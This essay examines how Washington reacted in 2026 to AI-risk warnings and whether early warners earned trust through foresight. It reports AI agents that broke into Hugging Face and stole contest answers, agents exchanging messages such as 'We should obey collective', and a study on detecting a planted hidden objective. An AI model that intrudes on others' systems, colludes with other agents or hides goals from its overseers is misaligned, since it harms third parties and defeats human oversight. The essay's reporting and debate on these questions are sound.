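The kill switch bill has the clearest link to the break-in. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reports that its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, said the danger was "no longer theoretical" and named the attack on Hugging Face. Obernolte's revision could well have appeared that week without the break-in. Alexander, who was pleased with both bills, thought it might be too soon to credit the hack.

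Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in a proposal that Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow a government. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. The United States would have to seek international agreements for a worldwide ban.

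Sanders and Casar cited the summer's incidents to justify the bill and quoted messages that investigators had found among the agents, including "We should obey collective". They also quoted OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had all promised in some form to stop or delay development if it became unsafe. Sanders and Casar didn't say that anyone had predicted the incidents, so their announcement is not evidence that people who had warned about AI gained authority from their foresight.

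The warners had influenced both politicians in other ways, through a book and a video, before there were events the two men could point to. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Casar became convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that Sanders had appeared, months before the break-in, in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the safety organisation Palisade Research.

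### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. According to the *Los Angeles Times* column *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, and Yudkowsky had tried for years, "with little luck", to make people see the urgency. Yudkowsky named the day "Coxon Day" and wished a happy one to everyone who would one day celebrate it.

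"Little luck" understates the reach of Yudkowsky, a bestselling author whose views had reached a White House briefing in 2023. Even so, one post by Coxon, an unknown researcher, drew far more attention in a week than Yudkowsky had drawn in two decades, which counts against the idea that foresight earns a hearing. Coxon had no record of forecasts and had worked in AI for about three years, including about four months at Anthropic.

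Coxon's job is part of the explanation. Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology policy, said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. That can't be true of everyone in Congress, since Hinton and Bengio had been warning in public since 2023, but many members may not have been listening. Coxon had also given up his unvested Anthropic shares when he left. He still held shares in OpenAI, and by November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Critics therefore could not easily accuse him of promoting his own investment.

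Insider status alone doesn't explain the response to Coxon. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over similar concerns in 2024, and Congress barely responded. The employees who signed the July letter included far more senior people than Coxon. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before him and has since written that humanity may not survive the race, but he did not become famous for it. Coxon's plainer wording may have mattered. He said that his colleagues thought their work might kill everyone, while the letter asked for "technical and governance tools".

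Talk of AI catastrophe was ordinary inside the laboratories. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that researchers may use a 10 percent chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Coxon rejected the word "whistleblower" because, he said, he had revealed no secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

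That makes him a good source on what researchers believe, but a much weaker one on whether they are right. A Washington Post editorial objected that the people who build today's AI have no special knowledge of future machines. The objection is fair if Hubinger's 10 percent is treated as a measurement. Hinton finds the figure reasonable but says that nobody knows how to estimate it. However, insiders know other things relevant to the risk, such as whether their company's safeguards work, how often its models misbehave and what it plans to build next. The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in only because one of the companies involved had caught it.

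### Who helped Coxon

Coxon also came from the community whose warnings had drawn less attention than his. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent part of his twenties among London's rationalists. At OpenAI he noticed when Kokotajlo and others left. For years none of this made him act. He worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, even after a friend who thought the work was dangerous tried to talk him out of it. He assumed that governments would slow things down if necessary.

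Coxon's supporters helped publicise his announcement. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a report by the news site Pirate Wires that DEY., a communications firm that represents Yudkowsky, was trying to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. That day a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he said, "Not at all." He later told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it.

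The email was sent the day after the post, so it doesn't contradict what he told the Post. It is harder to reconcile with his answer on Fox, unless the firm was acting without him, and two people told Pirate Wires that it wasn't. Neither he nor the firm answered the site's questions. If the report is right, Coxon misled viewers about who was helping him, which is a good reason to check his other statements. His most important statement, about what his colleagues believe, doesn't depend on his honesty, because several of them confirmed it under their own names.

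A booking email doesn't explain 150 million views either, since publicists work for many causes and hardly ever get such a result. Organisation probably mattered more afterwards, when politicians wanted to talk to somebody. Soares says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he had a meeting planned with one representative, and about six came through the room asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Soares could answer them because he was already in Washington and had spent years on the subject.

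### Congress and the Senate briefing

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican close to Trump, wanted a special session on AI. Others proposed a select committee or a new regulator. But the House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. The extreme prediction that had made Coxon's post spread also gave the senior Democrat on one committee a reason to discount it. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

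Sanders invited senators to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September with Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts this with the Senate's AI forums in 2023, where technology executives discussed which rules they could accept. None of the leading companies had a speaker at Sanders's briefing.

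Sanders's guests each gave the senators a different reason to listen. Hinton was a famous scientist, Tegmark had campaigned for caution for years, and Cotra had new evidence from investigating the break-in and could describe what the agents did. Yudkowsky would have been an obvious choice if having been right early were enough. The invitation also covered "the recent incident" before the wider dangers of AI.

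The year's events suggest that the break-in did most to convince politicians that there was a problem, and that Coxon did most to make it urgent. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week of September as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Foresight had a mainly indirect effect, through the book that persuaded Casar, the one that Coxon read at school, and the answers that Soares had ready. AI was also far more capable than in 2024, when Kokotajlo resigned, and an election was two months away, so nobody can say how Coxon's post would have fared without these other causes.

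Even people who knew the predictions well seem to have needed an event to feel the risk. Altman, who by Alexander's account has read all the literature on AI risk, said the Hugging Face hack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". This baffled Alexander, who thought anyone familiar with the arguments should have fully expected the hack. He said he would have trusted Altman more if Altman had not been surprised.

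### Dismissals and the charge of a power grab

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he worried about losing to China. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz also quote a former official who said people in the administration were afraid of getting ahead of the president. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Coxon's warning a coordinated media operation designed to scare the public. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up the fear.

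Republicans did not all agree, and a politician could distrust the messengers and still want to do something about the problem. Senator Ted Cruz shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes, but he also said "This is scary stuff" on television and worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about biological and nuclear threats from AI. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the hack.

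The most serious accusation was that the companies wanted to form a cartel. After Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown, and Altman supported it. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors and protect the companies that had raced ahead, while outside evaluators from the same San Francisco circle decided who had passed. Vice President Vance asked why the largest companies were begging the government to regulate them.

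Others examined funding and financial motives. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that issue warnings about AI. The Stanford Review traced the two nonprofits behind the July letter to effective altruist funders and noted that Anthropic was among the largest sources of donations to both Lieu and Obernolte. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look like cautious leaders.

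Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had paused training its most advanced models. Zvi argued that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their staff from talking about extinction, or leave the most worried feeling that they had to resign before speaking. Opponents of regulation were also well organised, with lobbyists in Washington and industry groups spending tens of millions of dollars on elections. A super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, was using money from OpenAI's president to fight state regulation.

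The accusation fits some proposals much better than others. OpenAI asked Congress for national rules based on practices it said it already followed. In October somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to Obernolte's but weaker. Rules like these could easily suit the companies that wrote them. Sanders and Casar's bill could not suit those companies, because it would stop their most valuable work and allow the government to dissolve them. MIRI, which wants development to halt, would gain nothing from an Anthropic monopoly.

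Alexander was delighted by the July letter, but he put the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind it at about 30 percent, which is a large concession. Critics are also right that groups with the same funders are not independent witnesses. But coordination doesn't show whether the groups are sincere, because people would coordinate whether they believed in a danger or were making it up.

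### Critics of a different kind

Critics on the left accused the same executives of changing the subject. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get extremely rich. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Los Angeles Times that militaries already use these systems to kill people. The technology writer Karl Bode thinks the panic hides the weakness of American regulators.

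Bode's point is easier to reconcile with the warners' than either side tends to suggest. When Casar announced the ban, he complained that the most advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. A regulator with enough staff and power to investigate a hacked company today would also be better prepared for something worse. Proposals to make companies report serious incidents would help with both too. Shoker's complaint about priorities remains, though, because the time a senator spends on extinction leaves less for military AI.

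Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, raised a more basic objection. She told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof so that it doesn't become a religious argument. In the same article, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a cleverer AI could kill 8.3 billion people by tricking a human into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that this would work, because biological construction depends on getting the order, temperature and surroundings exactly right.

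Khlaaf's objection is strong against the prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to confirm it. The objection is weaker against the claims that lead up to that prediction. For example, anyone who said in 2025 that trained agents would break rules to complete tasks made a prediction that could have been false but turned out to be correct. The people making these warnings could answer her better by saying now which results over the next two years would count against them, and by also letting others score their old documents, some of which Luke Muehlhauser has already scored.

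### From September to December

Around the end of September, the White House gave a lunch for technology leaders, who signed a "morally binding" accord on AI safety, meaning that no court could enforce it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that the accord allowed the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards, and called on them to admit outside evaluators. On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. Less than three weeks earlier, he had called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

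The executives had gained a hearing in Washington by building the technology. By late October, however, lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

Trump's position kept shifting, but only slightly. He told Reuters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation. That month Zvi was still urging his readers not to give up on government action. The accord, the task force and the voluntary tests were in place, but all depended on the cooperation of the companies or the president. Congress had not yet approved the ban, the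 kill switch or the compulsory audits.

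## Does being right early make someone an expert?

The lawmakers who questioned Soares in September 2026 had little time to study the arguments about AI themselves. As a shortcut, people in their position can trust whoever saw the technology coming. Dylan Matthews, who had once dismissed the people warning about AI, made the best case for doing so in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026).

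### A sceptic changes his mind

Matthews, a journalist, went to his first effective altruism conference in 2015. He knew the movement mainly for malaria nets and cage-free eggs, and he was surprised that most people there wanted to talk about AI. Bostrom, Soares, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk sat on the main panel. Matthews then wrote an article for the news site Vox. He feared that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting people who could have helped the world's poorest.

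Matthews took this back on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. He now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. At the conference he had met Olah, the future Anthropic co-founder, and Amanda Askell, a philosophy student who now shapes Claude's personality. He had also met Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal who later founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. All three bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important, which Matthews had thought was a bad bet.

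He gives two reasons for his error. First, he assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither group was doing so, and he now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or less interested in it. Second, he distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He still thinks such speculation often goes wrong, but in this case it worked "shockingly well".

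Matthews concludes from this that he should trust the people who expected transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". He also says that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and that their main mistake was underestimating revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. A group that repeatedly makes surprising forecasts that come true, or turn out too cautious, is less likely to have been lucky the first time.

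Matthews still doesn't agree with the warners about everything. He says that failing to adopt their exact view of the danger was not his mistake, since they disagreed about it among themselves. He remains extremely sceptical that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, and he doesn't expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert soon. In 2015 he would have dismissed such predictions, but now he would listen to the case for them. He compares the warners to Edward Keenan, a historian who thought the collectivisation of farming mattered more to Russia than the revolution of 1917. Nobody could call Keenan a fool, even if other historians could call him crazy.

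That comparison supports listening to the people who gave the warnings, which is much less than trusting them "much, much more". Matthews moves between the two without saying how much his extra trust should change anyone's estimate of the danger.

He also has a stake in the question because he now works for Coefficient Giving, as he tells his readers, and is judging the record of his colleagues and their grantees. That doesn't make him insincere, since someone who had changed his mind would be more likely to take the job. He may also mainly remember the people who succeeded. He says he doesn't remember everyone he met in 2015, and the three people he describes at length all became prominent.

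### Foresight and usefulness

When Matthews posted the essay on the forum, one reader objected that foresight about AI progress is not evidence that AI safety work has done any good. The reader argued that public figures might have voiced the same worries without the AI safety community, because *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made everyone familiar with dangerous machines. MIRI had existed for 25 years and Redwood for five, and the reader couldn't name a breakthrough from either. The reader also thought AI companies would probably have studied the insides of their models anyway, because customers don't like a product that nobody understands.

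Another reader accepted the distinction but still sided with Matthews. The reader had thought that AI would come to nothing and that a well-known forecast of human-level AI by about 2047 was absurdly early. Because they had been so wrong about progress, they saw reason to trust the community more, even if its work had achieved nothing.

A third participant listed what effective altruists had helped to build, including government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and training programmes for researchers. Someone pointed out that this didn't answer the sceptic, who doubted whether such things make AI safer. The participant partly agreed but said that AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

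The most concrete exchange concerned an experiment in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while a fourth that could only send the model questions did not. A defender offered this as proof that interpretability tools can detect a misaligned model. The sceptic compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. Both descriptions seem fair, since the tools did work, but under favourable conditions and on a flaw the researchers had planted.

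The objection is right that predicting a problem and helping to solve it are different abilities. A meteorologist who correctly forecasts a flood may know nothing about building dams. Foresight does help somewhat, because people rarely work on a problem they don't believe in, and starting early gives them more time. But evidence that their work helped has to come from the work itself, not from the prediction.

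One commenter wanted to extend Matthews's trust to researchers who think that AI systems might be conscious. The commenter wrote that this idea sounds as implausible today as transformative AI did in 2015. The same argument would support any idea that sounds implausible now. Those researchers may be right, but Olah's good judgment about the future of AI is very little evidence about consciousness.

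### Five claims in one warning

People who say the warners were right may mean any of at least five claims: that AI would become very powerful, that it would do so soon, that AI systems would pursue goals nobody intended, that the default result is human extinction, and that the policy the warners propose is the right one. Someone could accept any of the first three without accepting the last two.

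The prediction that AI would become very powerful has largely come true. Erik Hoel (2026), who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, was known as both an alarmist and a sceptic. He used to doubt that AI models would keep improving, but each time his doubts seemed justified, developers found another way to improve the models. In the summer of 2026 AI solved some of the greatest open problems in mathematics, and in September he listed what he had got wrong. He still wonders whether AI will struggle with matters of taste, where no computer can check the answer.

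The evidence on timing is more mixed, because the early warners disagreed about dates. They were right to expect very capable AI within their lifetimes when many experts considered that unlikely or unknowable, but some expected it far too early. A LessWrong commenter could think of only two people, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, who foresaw the present pace long in advance and for the right reason, the growth of computing power. Legg co-founded DeepMind, so one of the best early forecasts came from someone who set out to build the technology. Nobody has yet built an AI that surpasses people at everything, so predictions about when that will happen remain open.

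The July 2026 break-in is good evidence that AI systems can do things their makers never intended. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the incident shows negligence and doesn't support fears of superintelligence. He compares OpenAI's conduct to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. The two readings are compatible, because negligence explains how the agents were able to reach another company's computers but not why they stole the answers once they could. Newport's reading matters more for the claim about extinction, because if such incidents require carelessness, careful companies might avoid the worst ones.

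No event up to December 2026 has tested whether extinction is the default result of building superhuman AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) helps explain why the news changes so few minds on this question. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. In the average pair, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, and 26 percent were about forecasts. Only 19 percent were about present facts, and even fewer were about values.

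Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people overstate the risk from AI, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure. The break-in was a failure that people recovered from, so each could fit it into his existing view. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but this pattern is probably common.

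*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a rough idea of how divided the wider field was before the events of 2026. Its survey received answers from 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those contacted. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Many did not know basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63 percent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival.

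The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. People who warn about AI could conclude that the sceptics haven't done the reading, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, uneasy about estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070, suspected a related problem in how people discover and share arguments. Someone convinced of the danger may spend years improving the case for it, while someone unconvinced studies something else. If so, the arguments in circulation would make extinction look more likely than it is.

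Whether a policy is right also depends on questions such as whether other countries would obey it and how much risk is acceptable. Hoel's argument shows that someone can demand strict control without believing that extinction is likely. He recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. Hoel thinks the chance that AI will cause human extinction is far higher, so he wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies immediately. Someone could be more pessimistic than Hoel and still oppose a ban because they think nobody could enforce it.

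The early warners disagree about policy. Soares and Olah both attended the 2015 conference, but Soares wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Olah helped found a company that develops it. A minister who decides to trust the AI safety community still has to choose between them.

### Yudkowsky's failed predictions

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky, the community's most famous voice warning about AI, deserved no more deference than anyone else who was intelligent and had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel wrote most of it after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, and he worried that new members were adopting Yudkowsky's estimates because of who he was. Garfinkel himself thought the danger deserved extremely serious attention, and he put the chance of an AI catastrophe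 this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

The post describes six episodes that Garfinkel considered mistakes or signs of overconfidence. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed human beings, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined that a few programmers with one deep insight would write such an AI in a basement, using little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and later developments have supported him on that point. Hoel estimates that OpenAI alone has spent the equivalent of five to ten Manhattan Projects. Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, and praised a project that turned out to be a dead end.

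Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. He thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and had relied too much on a theorem about rational choice. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of these mistakes.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. After reading the replies, he conceded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he had used the examples that first came to mind, and that he should have defended his conclusion more fully or dropped it. A list like this can show that some of Yudkowsky's bold predictions failed, but not how often they did, because it leaves out the ones that came true.

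The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record, and that cautious people have cleaner records largely because they never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still give a lot of weight to Yudkowsky's general view. He thought deferring to someone is useful mainly for learning which ideas to take seriously, and much less for getting exact probabilities.

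Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the exact probabilities mattered a great deal for deciding what to fund. If a funder wants to prevent an engineered pandemic from ending humanity, a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone anyway halves the value of that work. If the chance is 99.99 percent, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work matters in only one future out of 10,000. At 95 percent, which another participant thought closer to Yudkowsky's real view, it matters in one out of 20. Ngo answered that a funder should divide its money among several views of the world rather than apply one person's number to everything. That would prevent the most extreme results, but the funder would still have to decide how much money each view gets.

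One commenter took a middle position. They thought Yudkowsky had been about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between 2004 and 2014, but advised readers to move towards his view that humanity is probably doomed without adopting a figure like 99 percent.

Garfinkel's most useful argument is about pioneers in general. The first person to take an idea seriously has usually thought about it longest, which is a reason to listen to them. But they may have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it, and they may also have grown attached to their theory. Garfinkel compared pioneers to the first person to suspect that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, who isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. He added that people who resisted an idea and later accepted it have shown at least some openness to evidence, and he gave Karnofsky as an example.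 By that reasoning, Matthews also deserves a little extra trust.

### Asking an AI model to judge the early papers

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who had been MIRI's director when GiveWell turned it down, asked Claude to read four documents from before 2015 and say how prescient they seemed and which of their claims were clearly false. The documents were a paper Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI would have, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

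According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky's paper and Bostrom's book were mostly right about the problem and mostly wrong about the technology. Researchers have since observed some of the drives that Omohundro described, though in AI systems unlike those he expected. Claude judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the 2013 conversation.

This roughly agrees with Garfinkel's list, which is reassuring because Muehlhauser is much closer to the early warners. But he chose the documents himself, and he told the model to look for its own errors without checking its verdicts. The model had also been trained on text that showed which ideas had become famous, and it was made by Anthropic, whose chief executive took part in the 2013 conversation. "The problem" is also vague, since many different events could count as confirming that powerful AI would be hard to control.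 The exercise would be more convincing if someone repeated it with several companies' models and included papers from the same years by people who thought there was no danger.

Being wrong about the technology weakens some claims more than others. Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap by a small team depended heavily on how AI works, but his argument that people struggle to specify exactly what they want did not, and it still applied after the move to deep learning.

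### The forecasting tournament

Garfinkel and Muehlhauser chose what to score after they knew the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided that problem by collecting predictions in advance. Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, it brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term prediction. The institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

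By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in a report and in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
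| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures support Matthews to some extent. The people with the best general forecasting records did worse on AI than the experts, so a reader who deferred to superforecasters out of epistemic modesty would have been more surprised than one who deferred to the experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier project by Steinhardt. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, but by the second year only the researchers had improved.

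Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy did not indicate whether the worried or the unworried participants were right about catastrophe.

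This is the most direct test so far of the inference from "they were right about recent AI" to "they are right about extinction", and it does not support it. But the test is limited because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. A person who understood AI well could have lost marks on other questions, such as one about the price of hydrogen. The next answers are due in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk.

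### Remembered successes

A track record can look much better than it is when people forget the failures. Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, gives two examples besides Zitron. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86 percent of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that only 7 percent had. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation that never came, and in 1971 he said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. According to a book that Luu cites, Ehrlich seldom admitted these mistakes but happily took credit for foreseeing AIDS and global warming.

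People can also forget whole groups that were wrong. In a hypothetical example, 20 groups each make a strange prediction and are mocked for it. None has special insight, but each has an independent 10 percent chance of being right by luck. The chance that all of them are wrong is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one is right is about 88 percent. If one is right, journalists will write about it and its members will sincerely remember being mocked, but hardly anyone will interview the other groups.

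If someone had picked one group in advance, its chance of being right by luck would have been only 10 percent. Matthews met the AI safety community years before events proved it right about AI progress, so his example is better than one found by searching history for successful outcasts. But he probably wouldn't have written the essay if the community had been wrong, and his readers don't know how many other strange groups he met as a journalist.

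### What a success should change

As a second invented example, suppose a group has a 20 percent chance of having unusually good judgment, and that its prediction is twice as likely to come true if it does. If the prediction comes true, the odds of good judgment double from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability to 33 percent. Trust in the group should rise, but it is still more likely than not to have ordinary judgment.

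A vague prediction, such as "AI will improve", would come true for almost anyone, so it should barely change the odds that the person who made it has good judgment. A specific prediction that most informed people expect to fail should change them much more if it succeeds, provided that good judgment would make success more likely. Repeated successes raise the odds further, and failures lower them. Suppose an ordinary prediction has a 40 percent chance of success when made by someone with good judgment and a 20 percent chance when made by someone without it. A failure then multiplies the odds by 60/80, or 0.75.

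| What the group has done | Odds of good judgment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| One success | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Three independent successes | 0.25 × 2^3 = 2 | 67% |
| One risky success, ten times as likely with good judgment | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 71% |
| Three successes and four failures | 0.25 × 2^3 × 0.75^4 = 0.63 | 39% |

An observer who remembers the three successes and forgets the four failures will estimate the probability at 67 percent when it should be 39 percent.

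The successes also need to be independent. The four AI results in the tournament all depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so someone who foresaw that improvement could get all four right. If each were a separate test, the four results together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but they are closer to one impressive success than to four.

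Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast comes closer to the kind of prediction that counts as strong evidence in this calculation, because it was specific and surprising. But "good judgment" in the table means judgment about the kind of thing the group predicted. Kokotajlo's record of forecasting what AI can do is a good reason to consult him about next year's models. To be trusted as much about loss of control, he or anyone else would need a record of correctly predicting which safety measures would fail and which would hold.
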